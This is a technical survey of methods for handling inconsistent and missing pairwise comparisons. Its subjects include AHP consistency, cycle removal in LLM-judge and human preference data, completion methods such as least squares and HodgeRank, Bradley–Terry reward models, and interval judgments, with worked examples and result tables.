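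Maceika, Bugajev and Šostak (2025), in *Improving AHP Consistency Through Cognitive Collaboration with Large Language Models*, reviewed 24 methodological articles, most of them from 2023 to 2025, and found that automatic correction is the dominant approach. One evolutionary algorithm pushes the consistency ratio below 0.0001. They object that such methods treat judgments as a noisy signal to clean and can produce a matrix the expert never intended. They also cite simulations by Sato and Tan, who found no significant correlation between the consistency ratio and two measures of decision quality. Maceika et al. instead propose that a language model explain the contradiction and let the expert correct it.

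### Removing cycles from an LLM judge's verdicts

Developers usually can't go back to the annotator, who may have made one comparison on a prompt and moved on. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) comes closest to the analyst's practice. Its developers repeatedly train a reward model, test it on labels that people have verified, and collect new examples similar to those it gets wrong or predicts with low confidence. Where the original labels form cycles that contradict a reward model aligned with the verified data, the pipeline corrects those labels or gives them less weight. Like the analyst, the developers check doubtful comparisons further, but they use a model rather than the original annotator to decide which label to trust.

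Topological Consensus Rewards is a fully automatic alternative that uses verdicts from an LLM judge to train a policy without a separate reward model. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) first called it Deconflicted Graph Rewards in *Taming the Judge*, then renamed it in a 2026 revision.

They measure the problem by the cycle incidence rate, the percentage of prompts whose comparisons contain at least one preference cycle. Several judges compared every pair among four responses to prompts from RewardBench 2, a public test set for reward models, and their rates were roughly 5–9%. A judge choosing at random would have a rate of 62.5%, because only 24 of the 64 possible outcomes of six comparisons are free of cycles. With five responses, the random rate would be 88%, so rates are comparable only when the number of responses per prompt is the same.

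The algorithm has four steps:

1. **Preference graph.** The judge compares every pair of responses to a prompt. Each win becomes an arrow from the winner to the loser, and a tie adds no arrow.
2. **Greedy ordering.** The algorithm ranks the responses by repeatedly picking the one with the largest surplus of wins over losses among those left. It places any response with no remaining wins at the bottom.
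3. **Removal of backward edges.** It deletes every arrow that runs from a lower-ranked response to a higher-ranked one. The remaining arrows all point down the ranking, so they can't form a cycle.
4. **Net-degree rewards.** Each response's score is its remaining wins minus its remaining losses. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, and reinforcement learning then favours responses with positive values.

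Suppose a judge compares every pair among five responses. Nine of the ten verdicts fit the order A, B, C, D, E, but the judge also prefers E to A. That verdict creates three cycles, each containing A, E and one of the other three responses. If the ordering starts with A, the algorithm ranks the responses A to E and deletes only E's win over A.

| Response | Wins and losses before | Reward before | Wins and losses after | Reward after |
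|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 1 | 1.12 | 3, 0 | 1.32 |
| B | 3, 1 | 1.12 | 3, 1 | 0.88 |
| C | 2, 2 | 0 | 2, 2 | 0 |
| D | 1, 3 | −1.12 | 1, 3 | −0.88 |
| E | 1, 3 | −1.12 | 0, 3 | −1.32 |

The repair separates A from B and D from E, two pairs that had equal rewards before. But A and B both begin with a surplus of two, so the greedy step could also have started with B. It could then have ranked the responses B, A, C, D, E and deleted two verdicts, including A's win over B. Checking all 120 possible orders avoids this. The first version of *Taming the Judge* recommends this exhaustive search for up to ten responses, while the revision uses the greedy method.

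The exhaustive search finds the maximum acyclic subgraph, the largest set of comparisons that contains no cycle. When every pair has a verdict and all verdicts count equally, its order is also the Kemeny ranking, the one that disagrees with the fewest comparisons. A statistical reason to want this ranking is that it makes the data most probable if one true order exists and the judge gets each comparison right independently, with the same probability p above one half. Under these assumptions, an order that agrees with *a* verdicts and disagrees with *d* gives the data a probability of pᵃ(1 − p)ᵈ, which is highest when *d* is smallest because *a* + *d* is fixed.

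### What the training runs found

Liu and colleagues trained two of Alibaba's open models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 Chinese and English queries from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, judged the responses. They compared their rewards with each response's win rate and Elo rating, a measure adapted from chess. Other language models graded the trained models on Arena-Hard (difficult prompts in coding, mathematics and writing), MT-Bench (two-turn conversations) and WritingBench.

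| Model and reward | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench, turn 1 | MT-Bench, turn 2 | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, before training | 49.0 | 7.25 | 6.86 | 7.95 |
| 14B, win rate | 51.4 | 7.65 | 7.23 | 8.40 |
| 14B, Elo | 51.8 | 7.83 | 6.91 | 8.39 |
| 14B, cycles removed | 52.7 | 8.00 | 7.56 | 8.42 |
| 8B, before training | 49.0 | 6.51 | 5.53 | 7.66 |
| 8B, win rate | 51.8 | 6.76 | 6.80 | 8.37 |
| 8B, Elo | 51.1 | 7.33 | 6.68 | 8.20 |
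| 8B, cycles removed | 52.3 | 7.45 | 6.78 | 8.32 |

Removing cycles gave the best result on every measure for the larger model. For the smaller one, the plain win rate was slightly better on WritingBench and on the second turn of MT-Bench. These figures come from the first version, which reports the best score at any training step in two runs. They have no error bars, unlike the five-seed results in the revision. Reporting the best score also favours methods whose scores fluctuate.

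Changing only the wording of the judge's instructions shifted the win-rate method's Arena-Hard score between 50.0 and 51.4, about as much as removing cycles improved it. Still, removing cycles scored higher under all four wordings, by 0.6 to 1.5 points. The choice of verdicts to delete also seems to matter. Under one wording, the win-rate method scored 51.2, deleting randomly chosen verdicts to break cycles scored 51.6, and the full method scored 52.7. Reversing randomly chosen verdicts instead of deleting them scored 51.0, though reversing well-chosen ones might do better.

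The size of the gain is a little surprising. Without ties, win-rate rewards are identical to net-degree rewards before any deletion, so the two methods differ only on prompts that contain a cycle. If cycles were as rare in training as on RewardBench 2, the repair would have changed the rewards on fewer than one prompt in ten. Cycles may well be more common in training, where all the responses come from the same model and are harder to tell apart.

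Liu and colleagues also report that judge instructions that led to higher accuracy produced more cycles, with a correlation of 0.98 across the four wordings. I would not read much into this, because ties alone could produce much of the correlation. A tie counts as a wrong answer but can't form part of a cycle. One of the four instructions was to declare a tie whenever in doubt, and it had both the lowest accuracy (76.8%) and the lowest cycle rate (2.3%).

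### Filtering a judge's training data

Developers can also remove cycles earlier, when they train the judge itself. In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a strong model, Qwen2.5-Max, compare 14 language models' answers to questions from AlpacaEval, a public set of open-ended instructions. They presented each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if the model's choice changed with the order.

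For each question, they looked for groups of responses in which a chain of wins and ties leads from every member to every other. Within each group, they discarded the original verdicts and ranked the responses by total wins. They then kept only the training examples that agreed with the new ranking, about 80% of the data. Unlike Topological Consensus Rewards, this method doesn't try to minimize deletions.

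Yu and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as a judge on either the raw or the filtered data. They tested it on answers from seven other models and measured the share of responses that belonged to a non-transitive group. This share averaged 64.28% with the raw data and 50.50% with the filtered data. Deleting a random fifth of the data made almost no difference, so the improvement depended on which examples they removed. These percentages are not comparable with the cycle incidence rate, because they count responses rather than prompts and treat ties as links in both directions. For example, if A beats B and C ties with both, all three count as non-transitive.

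Agreement with human annotators rose much less, from 66.5% to 67.1%. On a test of about 650 questions, the judge agreed with them on roughly four more. The filtered data from one of the five question sets reduced non-transitivity the most, by 15.6 points, but left human agreement unchanged at 66.9%. There is little sign that the filter made the judge more accurate as well as more consistent.

### When removing cycles removes errors

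The case for deletion is that random errors spanning much of the ranking should appear in more cycles than correct verdicts do. If a judge wrongly prefers E to A, every response ranked between them forms a cycle with A and E whenever the judge compares it correctly with both. A correct verdict appears in a cycle only if the judge gets another comparison in that cycle wrong. If the judge is right with probability p, these errors should appear in about p/(1 − p) times as many cycles as correct verdicts, or four times as many when p is 80%.

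Liu and colleagues checked this in simulations with 8 to 12 responses and judges that were right 70–90% of the time. On average, 85% of the deleted verdicts were errors, compared with 20% of all verdicts. But their tests of group size in training used only four to seven responses, and smaller groups give the algorithm fewer verdicts to check against each other. A calculation covering all 64 possible outcomes for four responses and an 80% accurate judge shows that only 53% of the verdicts deleted are errors when an exact search breaks ties at random.

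Real judges also don't seem to make independent errors. With its most accurate instructions, Qwen3-32B picked the right response in 85.7% of comparisons on RewardBench 2 and produced cycles on 6.7% of prompts. At that accuracy, independent errors would produce cycles on about 34%. Ties explain part of the gap, but a judge that misreads one response may rank it wrongly against all the others. The comparisons then form a consistent order with no cycle to detect, so repair leaves the errors in place. The same would happen with a judge that ranks responses only by length.

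Deletion can remove the only correct verdict. Suppose E is the only answer in the five-response example that avoids a factual error. The judge notices the error when comparing E with A, but chooses the more polished writing in the other comparisons. The ten verdicts are the same as before, so the algorithm again deletes E's win over A and lowers E's reward from −1.12 to −1.32. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may discard valid preferences when intransitivity is genuine, and suggest using several judges or the judge's confidence to distinguish genuine intransitivity from error.

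Repairing the comparisons can also make a Bradley–Terry reward model overconfident, because it removes contradictions that show how uncertain a preference is. Fitted to the ten raw verdicts, the model already gives A an 88% chance of beating E, even though E won their only direct comparison. After the deletion, all the verdicts agree with one order, so no finite scores fit best. Topological Consensus Rewards avoids this problem by counting wins and losses instead of fitting scores.

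### Cycle removal on human comparisons

All these training results come from LLM judges. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Judge Once*, removed cycles from human comparisons, but they used the result to test reward models rather than to train one. They collected about 94,000 judgments of 19 models' answers to questions about videos. They cleaned these judgments with the method from *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024), which adds up the evaluators' preferences so that opposite verdicts cancel, removes the remaining cycles and extracts a ranking.

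The greedy removal discarded 22% of the combined graph's edges, reducing them from 57,998 to 45,036. Yang and colleagues attribute the cycles to disagreements between annotators, so some of the discarded edges may have recorded real differences in taste. They did not compare the cleaned rankings with new human judgments. No one appears to have published a trial in which the same reward model is trained on human comparisons with and without their cycles, and the two versions are then tested on how well they predict people's choices.

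## Missing comparisons as quantities to be computed

Most pairs of items have never been compared, and deleting contradictory comparisons leaves even less data. Decision analysts often keep every judgment and calculate the missing ones, a method they call completion.

If the comparisons are consistent, n − 1 of them that link all n items determine the rest. For ten items, nine comparisons can be enough to determine all 45.

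Sometimes analysts have to work with incomplete comparisons. Csató and Bozóki describe a chess olympiad with 149 teams, where only 810 of the 11,026 possible pairings (7.3%) took place. Solving a system of linear equations was still enough to rank every team.

Experts are rarely consistent, though, so two chains of comparisons between the same two items usually imply different values for the missing comparison. The completion methods differ in how they resolve these conflicts.

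### Filling the gaps in a loop

Suppose an expert calls A twice as good as B, B three times as good as C, C twice as good as D, and A three times as good as D. The expert didn't compare A with C or B with D, so the comparison graph is a square. The first three judgments imply that A is 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 times as good as D. The expert said 3, so the judgments around the square are inconsistent by a factor of 4.

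Incomplete logarithmic least squares picks the scores w that minimise

Σ (ln a(i,j) − ln(w(i)/w(j)))², summed over the compared pairs only

The squared error is smallest when the misfit is spread equally over the four judgments, so each changes by a factor of the fourth root of 4, or about 1.41. Each missing entry is then the ratio of two fitted scores.

| Pair | Expert's judgment | Fitted to all four | Fitted without A against D |
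|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 2 | 1.41 | 2 |
| B against C | 3 | 2.12 | 3 |
| C against D | 2 | 1.41 | 2 |
| A against D | 3 | 4.24 | 12 |
| A against C | missing | 3 | 6 |
| B against D | missing | 3 | 6 |

Another way to get the same scores is to average over spanning trees, the sets of n − 1 comparisons that link all the items. The square has four spanning trees, each leaving out one judgment. A is 6 times as good as C in two of them and 1.5 times as good in the other two, which gives a geometric mean of 3.

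Harker's 1987 method adapts Saaty's eigenvector method instead. Saaty's equation for item i sums a(i,j)·w(j) over all j. Where a(i,j) is missing, Harker substitutes w(i)/w(j), so the term becomes w(i). The method therefore sets each missing entry to zero and adds 1 to the diagonal entry in the same row.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 1/2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1/3 | 2 | 2 |
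| D | 1/3 | 0 | 1/2 | 2 |

The principal eigenvector of this matrix gives the scores.

A third method fills in the missing entries with the values that minimize the largest eigenvalue of the completed matrix, and therefore Saaty's consistency index. For the square, both missing entries are again 3, which gives a largest eigenvalue of 4.12.

Ágoston and Csató (2023), in *A lexicographically optimal completion for pairwise comparison matrices with missing entries*, choose the missing values that make the worst triad as consistent as possible, then the second worst, and so on. In the square, A against C belongs to two triads. The triad with B would be consistent at 6 and the triad with D at 1.5, so the best compromise is 3, which leaves each off by a factor of 2. On a logarithmic scale, the calculation is a series of linear programs. It took 0.4 seconds for nine items with ten gaps, but almost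 seven minutes for 19 items with 45 gaps.

For fuzzy preference relations, Das and Kar fill each gap with the average of the estimates through intermediate items, the same estimates that go into the consistency level. In the square, the route from A to C through B gives a degree of 0.91 and the route through D gives 0.59. Their average is 0.75, which corresponds to a ratio of 3.

All five methods agree on the square. This is partly expected, because Csató, Ágoston and Bozóki (2023) proved in *On the coincidence of optimal completions for small pairwise comparison matrices* that least squares and eigenvalue minimisation always fill the gaps identically when there are at most four items. Working through the possible patterns of gaps shows that the lexicographic method gives the same values too. A developer with four responses to a prompt therefore doesn't have to choose among these three methods.

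Whether the comparisons form a loop matters much more. Without the comparison of A with D, the remaining three form a chain, which implies that A is 12 times as good as D. That ratio is above the top of Saaty's scale, and its fuzzy degree would be 1.07, above the maximum of 1. No remaining comparison contradicts the 12, whereas in the full data the expert's answer of 3 for A against D brought the estimate down to 4.24.

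Least squares, eigenvalue minimisation and the lexicographic method each give a unique answer if and only if the comparison graph is connected. If the graph splits into two unconnected parts, the analyst can multiply every score in one part by ten without making any judgment fit worse.

### The HodgeRank calculation

Statisticians arrived at the same least-squares method from a different direction. Jiang and colleagues developed HodgeRank for data such as film ratings, and their example was a Netflix dataset with 99% of its entries missing. They convert the ratings into a number Y(i,j) for each pair that says how much voters prefer i to j. One option is the average logarithm of the rating ratios, and another is the log-odds that a voter prefers i. They then choose scores s that minimise

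Σ w(i,j) · (s(i) − s(j) − Y(i,j))², summed over the compared pairs

where w(i,j) is the number of voters who compared the pair. If each pair has one judgment and Y(i,j) is ln a(i,j), this is exactly incomplete logarithmic least squares, with s as the logarithm of the decision analyst's scores.

The two fields also solve the same equations. Faramondi, Oliva and Bozóki (2020), in *Incomplete Analytic Hierarchy Process with Minimum Weighted Ordinal Violations*, write the decision analyst's version as L·s = b. The matrix L is the graph Laplacian, with each item's number of comparisons on its diagonal and −1 for every compared pair. The vector s contains the items' log-scores, and b contains the sum of each item's log-judgments. Each equation sets an item's log-score to the average, over its comparisons, of the other item's log-score plus the log-judgment between them. If D has a log-score of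 0 in the example, B's is ln 3. The comparison with B then places A at ln 3 + ln 2 and the comparison with D places it at ln 3, so A's log-score is their average, ln 4.24.

This equivalence is useful because algorithms can solve Laplacian equations in nearly linear time, as *HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation* (2017) points out. The method can therefore handle far more items than Saaty's matrices held. HodgeRank also keeps the cyclic part of the judgments, which the scores don't fit. In the example, this part accounts for 14% of the squared log-judgments.

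Jiang and colleagues stress that they score and rank the films directly from the available data, without first estimating the missing ratings. Anyone who wants a missing comparison can calculate it from the scores.

### When Bradley–Terry scores run off to infinity

HodgeRank needs a finite strength for every compared pair, and a single vote doesn't provide one. The version of HodgeRank in *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (2017) sets the log-odds of unanimous pairs to zero and leaves out every pair with a value of zero. If each pair has only one vote, this removes all the data. It also removes pairs whose votes split evenly, although an even split is good evidence of a tie.

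When one side wins every comparison, some analysts substitute a finite number for the infinite ratio of wins to losses. In a ranking of tennis players that Csató and Bozóki describe, a player who won all x matches against an opponent received a ratio of x + 2, so a single win counted as 3. The choice of substitute hardly affected the ranking, but moving the ratio closer to 1 for pairs with few matches had a much larger effect.

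Maximum likelihood for the Bradley–Terry model, the usual training loss for reward models, can use single votes directly, but it has a stricter condition for a unique answer. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, cite Ford's 1957 result that finite, unique scores exist only if the graph of wins is strongly connected, meaning that a path of wins leads from every item to every other. If some group of items never loses to the rest, the likelihood keeps rising as the gap between the two groups' scores grows.

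Acyclic comparisons always fail Ford's condition because the top item has no losses. If annotators had recorded only the winners in the square, Bradley–Terry would therefore have no finite solution. Least squares would still give finite scores if an analyst treated each win as a fixed ratio, such as 2.

The problem is common. When annotators compare every pair among four responses once, only 24 of the 64 possible outcomes satisfy Ford's condition, and each of those contains a cycle. At the cycle rates Liu and colleagues measured for LLM judges, and ignoring ties, a developer who fitted each prompt separately would get no finite scores for at least nine prompts in ten.

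A penalty on large scores gives a finite answer, but the strength of the penalty then determines how confident the model is. Suppose there is one comparison, and the developer adds λ times the sum of the two squared scores to the loss. For the same choice by the annotator, the fitted chance that the winner is better is 84% with λ = 0.1 and 97% with λ = 0.01.

### A reward model completes comparisons through features

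The comparison graph of a typical preference dataset consists mostly of disconnected pairs. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, note that each response usually appears in only one comparison, so N responses have N/2 comparisons. Using random comparisons to score each of N items separately would take on the order of N log N comparisons. They contrast these datasets with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare language models, which ranked 130 models with more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model.

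Isolated pairs form no loops or chains, so the methods above can't compute the missing comparisons from them. A reward model can still score every response because it converts the prompt and response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, and applies the same function to all embeddings. Training on a comparison changes this function and therefore the scores of responses that nobody compared.

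The reward model is thus itself a completion method. Its simplest form dates from 1973, when Springall made Bradley–Terry scores a weighted sum of known features, so that fitting the model became logistic regression on the differences between the two items' features. Suppose the reward is u × accuracy + v × brevity. If annotators preferred the more accurate of two history answers, fitting raises u, which also raises the predicted preference for the more accurate of two cooking answers.

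Instead of connectedness, a linear model requires that the feature differences in the data vary enough to identify every weight. If the two answers in every comparison are equally brief, no number of comparisons will identify v. If the more accurate answer is always briefer by the same margin, the data can't separate u from v. The comparisons also don't need to share a prompt, and Sun and colleagues give a theoretical argument for comparing responses across prompts.

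They also prove that a neural network trained this way learns the correct preference probabilities as the number of comparisons n grows, if the true reward is a smooth enough function of the embedding. However, the guarantee is weak for realistic embeddings. Apart from a logarithmic factor, their error bound shrinks like n^(−s/(s+d)), where s reflects smoothness and d is the number of entries in the embedding. With s = 4 and d = 1,000, a thousand times as many comparisons lower this part of the bound by only about 3%. Reward models do much better in practice, presumably because preferences depend on far fewer than a thousand directions in the embedding.

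A missing comparison can be computed through a loop of judgments about the same items, in which case contradictions between those judgments show up as misfit. It can also be computed from features of the answers, which assumes that what made one answer better will make another better too. A preference for longer answers in the training pairs therefore spreads to every other prompt.

### Which pairs to ask about

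If comparisons are expensive, a developer can choose which ones to collect so that the missing ones can be estimated precisely. To do this, the developer can treat each comparison as a wire with one unit of resistance in an electrical circuit. If the log-judgments have independent errors with equal variance, the variance of the estimated difference between two items is that variance multiplied by the effective resistance between them. Han and colleagues show that the error of Bradley–Terry scores also depends on effective resistance, and on how well the whole graph is connected.

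In the example, the chain from A to D has a resistance of 3. The direct comparison adds a parallel wire, which lowers the resistance to 0.75. Two routes of two wires each connect A and C, giving a resistance of 1, so the computed value for A against C is as precise as a single direct judgment would be.

With four items and three comparisons, a star, which compares one item with each of the others, has an average resistance of 1.5 over the six pairs, against 1.67 for a chain. With four comparisons, a square is best, at 0.83. The square does not contain the star, so no order of questions is best at every step.

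Csató and Bozóki discuss how to order the comparisons in online questionnaires, where respondents may quit at any time. For up to six items, researchers found the sets of comparisons whose scores were on average closest to those from the complete matrix. They then looked for an order of questions in which the comparisons answered so far form one of these sets as often as possible, and an experiment with people supported the results. *HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation* uses an active sampling algorithm to choose adaptively which pairs crowd workers compare.

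The best–worst method needs no such planning. The expert first names the best and the worst item, then compares each of the others with both. For n items this takes 2n − 3 comparisons, including the one between best and worst, so six items need nine comparisons instead of the 15 needed to compare every pair. Each of the other items forms a loop with the best and worst, which lets the analyst check the answers for consistency.

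Annotators could do the first step on a set of responses very quickly. Naming the best and worst of six responses settles the direction of nine pairs. But each of the four middle responses loses to the best and beats the worst, so only the stated strengths of preference can separate them. A pipeline that reduces these strengths to "chosen" and "rejected" would lose most of the benefit.

Choosing pairs at random requires more comparisons, because some items may never come up. If a developer includes each pair of n items with probability p, the graph is likely to be connected once p exceeds (ln n)/n by a reasonable margin. For 1,000 items this threshold is 0.7% of pairs, or about 3,450 comparisons, compared with the minimum of 999. At exactly the threshold, about one item is still expected to have no comparisons. Accurate scores need somewhat more comparisons than a connected graph does. Han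 and colleagues prove that the largest error in the Bradley–Terry scores shrinks to zero as n grows if every pair's probability exceeds the threshold by a further logarithmic factor and the true scores stay within a fixed range. Some pairs may be far more likely to be compared than others, as long as no pair's probability falls below that level.

### Rankings that contradict a direct comparison

Least squares can rank two items against their direct comparison, which decision analysts call an ordinal violation, even when the data contain no cycle. *Incomplete Pairwise Comparison Matrices and Weighting Methods* (Csató and Rónyai, 2015) gives the smallest example, which has seven items and 11 comparisons. Item 1 beats items 2, 6 and 7, item 2 beats 3 and 4, item 3 beats 4 and 5, item 4 beats 5 and 6, and item 5 beats 6 and 7. Every comparison agrees with the order from 1 to 7, yet least squares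 gives item 2 the highest score, above item 1.

This happens because least squares treats every win as a win by the same margin. On a scale where that margin is 49 points, the log-scores of the seven items are 34, 36, 24, 1, −14, −42 and −39. Item 1's score of 34 is the average of the 85 implied by its win over item 2 and the 7 and 10 implied by its wins over the weak items 6 and 7. Item 2 has one loss and two wins over opponents stronger than items 6 and 7, which average 36. Item 1 would have ranked first if nobody had compared it with items 6 and 7. With more items, the violation can be arbitrarily large.

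Eigenvalue minimisation has the same problem, and its ranking can also depend on the number used to represent a win. In an example with eight items, item 2 comes out ahead of item 1 if a win counts as 3, but behind if it counts as 4. This is awkward for data that record only winners, because the analyst has to make up that number.

The lexicographic method avoids such violations when the data are acyclic and all wins have equal strength. Csató (2023), in *How to choose a completion method for pairwise comparison matrices*, proves this using a completion that gives a pair the winning ratio α if a path of wins leads from one item to the other, and 1 otherwise. No triad in this completion is off by more than a factor of α. If i beat j but the lexicographic completion rated i below j against some third item k, the triad of i, j and k would be off by more than α, so the completion would not be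 optimal. Item i therefore does at least as well as j against every other item, and both the eigenvector and the geometric mean give it a higher score. Another remedy, from Faramondi and colleagues, is to find an order that respects the judgments as far as possible, giving strong ones more weight, and then fit least-squares scores within that order.

The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't penalise an item for beating weak opponents, since a larger lead always lowers the loss. A pair with the wrong order or equal scores adds at least 0.69 to the total loss. So if training on acyclic data brings the total below 0.69, the scores agree with every comparison. Reward models that fit stated margins by least squares lack this guarantee.

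Best–worst data can produce violations too. In one of Csató and Bozóki's examples with six items, the second item is judged nine times as good as the worst, while every other judgment is 2. The second item then scores 27.8% and the item judged best scores 26.5%. But only 56 of the 134 million possible best–worst matrices with six items and whole-number judgments from 2 to 9 have a violation.

### Where the methods disagree

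With five or more items, the completion methods can give different values for the same missing comparison. In an example from Csató and colleagues, only the comparison between items 1 and 5 is missing. The routes through the three other items imply ratios of 0.083, 0.083 and 0.714. Least squares takes their geometric mean, 0.171. The lexicographic method takes the midpoint of the lowest and highest on a logarithmic scale, 0.244, and eigenvalue minimisation gives 0.180. A single route that disagrees with the rest therefore affects the lexicographic method more than it affects the other methods.

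The choice of completion method can change the ranking. Ágoston and Csató give a five-item example with two missing comparisons, one of them between items 1 and 2. The lexicographic completion places item 2 ahead of item 1, with 6.6% of the total score against 6.2%. The other two methods place item 1 ahead, with about 6.9% against 6.3%. Ágoston and Csató suggest that such a case needs further investigation, and the simplest way to do that would be to ask about the missing pair. Ranking methods can also disagree when no comparisons are missing. *Pairwise ranking* (2011), which compares HodgeRank with two eigenvector methods, finds that the choice between methods can change the rank order arbitrarily.

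### Gaps that are not random

Fang and colleagues point out that statistical analyses usually assume that the choice of pairs to compare is unrelated to how good the items are. In practice, missing comparisons often carry information. Csató and Bozóki describe a ranking of academic journals that combines several published lists. A journal may be missing from a list because it is poor or because it is irrelevant to the people who made the list, and the data don't show which.

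The bias is worst if the answer affects whether anyone records it. Suppose 60 annotators prefer A to B and 40 prefer B to A, but half of those who prefer B find the choice too close and skip it. The recorded count is then 60 to 20, so the odds for A over B are 3 instead of 1.5. If the odds for B over C are 2, completion gives odds of 6 for A over C instead of 3. The error has spread to a pair that nobody skipped, and because the comparisons form a chain, every index would indicate perfect consistency.

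Training also creates gaps in a reward model's comparison data. Annotators compare responses that existing models wrote, but reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards responses that score higher than those. The reward model then has to fill in comparisons among these higher-scoring responses, where it has the least data.

### A completed entry is not evidence

A computed comparison follows from the others, so it can't confirm them. Treating it as a new observation makes the data look more consistent than they are. In the square, the squared log-misfit is 0.48. The expert made four comparisons, one more than the minimum of three, so the residual variance is 0.48 divided by one, or 0.48. The geometric consistency index of the completed matrix divides by three instead, as if the expert had made all six comparisons, giving 0.16.

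Saaty's consistency ratio has the same flaw unless the analyst changes the benchmark. The completed square has a consistency index of 0.040. Csató and Bozóki give an average index of 0.884 for complete random matrices of four items, so the ratio is 0.046, well below the usual limit of 0.1. For random matrices with two missing comparisons the average is only 0.306, so the ratio is 0.13 and the square fails. Csató and Bozóki also describe a person who compared six summer houses. With the usual benchmark the ratio stayed below 0.1 throughout, but the adjusted ratio jumped after the seventh answer, early enough to ask about that answer again.

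In Das and Kar's group of four experts, the one who answered least made only three comparisons, between one item and each of the other three. After completion filled in the rest, this expert received a perfect consistency level of 1.0, while the other experts, who had given more answers, scored between 0.87 and 0.97. A developer who weighted annotators by such a measure would favour those whose answers gave the fewest chances to catch a contradiction.

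## Imprecise judgments: intervals, strengths and "cannot compare"

Consistency indices, repair and completion all treat an answer as exact, whether it is a number or a choice of winner, but people often can't be that exact. Arbel (1989), in *Approximate articulation of preference and priority derivation*, observed that some people resist giving a single value on Saaty's scale because they are unsure how strong their preference is. Islam, Biswal and Alam (1997), in *Preference programming and inconsistent interval judgments*, reported that some of their respondents asked to give ranges instead.

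Asking for exact answers can create contradictions that aren't in the person's opinion. Suppose an expert thinks that A is two to four times as good as B, that B is one to three times as good as C, and that A is one to three times as good as C. If the expert must give single numbers and picks the middle of each range, the answers are 3, 2 and 2. Their consistency ratio is 0.117, which exceeds Saaty's threshold. Yet 2, 1 and 2 lie within the same ranges and are exactly consistent.

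Forced binary choices have a similar effect. An annotator who sees no difference between four responses but must pick a winner from every pair can only guess, and the guesses form a preference cycle more often than not. With a tie option, the same annotator would produce no cycles.

### Ranges instead of numbers

Saaty and Vargas (1987), in *Uncertainty and rank order in the analytic hierarchy process*, attached an interval of values to each judgment and estimated the probability that alternatives would exchange ranks. In an interval pairwise comparison matrix, each entry is a range [l, u], and the entry for the reverse comparison is [1/u, 1/l]. Stam and Duarte Silva (1997), in *Stochastic judgments in the AHP*, warn that a ranking from single values may reverse once the analyst allows for these ranges.

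Saaty and Vargas found it practically impossible to compute every eigenvector that a set of ranges allows. Arbel avoided the eigenvector by turning each range into two inequalities:

l(i,j) · w(j) ≤ w(i) ≤ u(i,j) · w(j)

The feasible region is the set of all scores w that satisfy every inequality. Since the inequalities are linear, Salo and Hämäläinen, in *Interactive Decision Support Through Interval Judgments*, could use linear programming to find the lowest and highest weight each alternative can have. They also used the feasible region to tighten the stated ranges. For the expert above, this gives:

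| Pair | Stated range | Tightened range |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 2 to 4 | 2 to 3 |
| B against C | 1 to 3 | 1 to 1.5 |
| A against C | 1 to 3 | 2 to 3 |

An expert says that A is at least twice as good as B, that B is at least as good as C, and that A is at most three times as good as C. The first two judgments imply that A is at least twice as good as C. Adding the third implies that A is at most three times as good as B, and B at most 1.5 times as good as C. If the expert had instead said that A was between 1/3 and 1 times as good as C, no scores would fit all three judgments.

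Salo and Hämäläinen run this check while the person is still answering. A new range is compatible with the earlier ones exactly when it overlaps the tightened range for that pair, so the software can flag a contradiction immediately.

Ranges can settle a choice before the person has given every answer. In one example, a person compares three cars using loose statements such as "Honda is three to four times better than Porsche" on cost. They also say that performance is at least three times as important as style, and that cost matters less than either. The Porsche's weight is then at least 0.46 and neither of the other cars' weights can exceed 0.33, so the Porsche ranks first.

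Two items' weight ranges can overlap even when their order is certain. In the A, B, C example, B's weight lies between 0.20 and 0.27 and C's between 0.18 and 0.25, but no feasible scores put C ahead of B. To see whether one item always ranks ahead of another, the analyst must check the tightened range for that pair.

### What it means for ranges to be consistent

The feasible region suggests a natural definition, under which ranges are consistent if at least one set of scores fits them all. Wang, Yang and Xu, in *Interval weight generation approaches based on consistency test and interval comparison matrices*, developed a test that needs no optimisation. As *A new DEA ranking system based on interval Cross Efficiency* (2014) states it, the ranges are consistent if and only if

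max over k of l(i,k) · l(k,j) ≤ min over k of u(i,k) · u(k,j), for every i and j

The test is exact for up to four items, but it can miss contradictions among five. Suppose an expert judges A to be two to three times as good as B, and gives the same range for B over C, C over D and D over E. A must then be at least 16 times as good as E. If the expert also says that A is only 1 to 9 times as good as E, and gives the range 1/9 to 9 for all other pairs, no scores fit. The test still passes, because it checks only routes through one intermediate item. Tightening the ranges through each item in turn catches contradictions in longer loops too.

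Other definitions multiply the ranges themselves. Liu's condition, which Cavallo and Brunelli (2017) discuss in *A general unified framework for interval pairwise comparison matrices*, requires the range for A against C to equal the range for A against B times the range for B against C, endpoint by endpoint. But a range times its reverse isn't 1. If A is two to four times as good as B, then B is 1/4 to 1/2 as good as A, and multiplying the two ranges gives 1/2 to 2, as if A could be twice as good as itself. Liu's condition can therefore hold for one ordering of the items and fail for another. Cavallo and Brunelli prove that it holds for every ordering only if every range is a single number.

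Their own preferred condition avoids this problem. It requires the midpoints of the ranges, on a logarithmic scale, to be consistent in the ordinary sense. Their index measures how far the ranges depart from this condition, with 1 meaning no departure. The index is 8 for the expert's stated ranges and 1.5 for the tightened ranges, although the same scores fit both. It therefore depends on how the expert words the ranges. The feasible-region definition is more useful for reward modelling because it tests whether any scores can reproduce the judgments.

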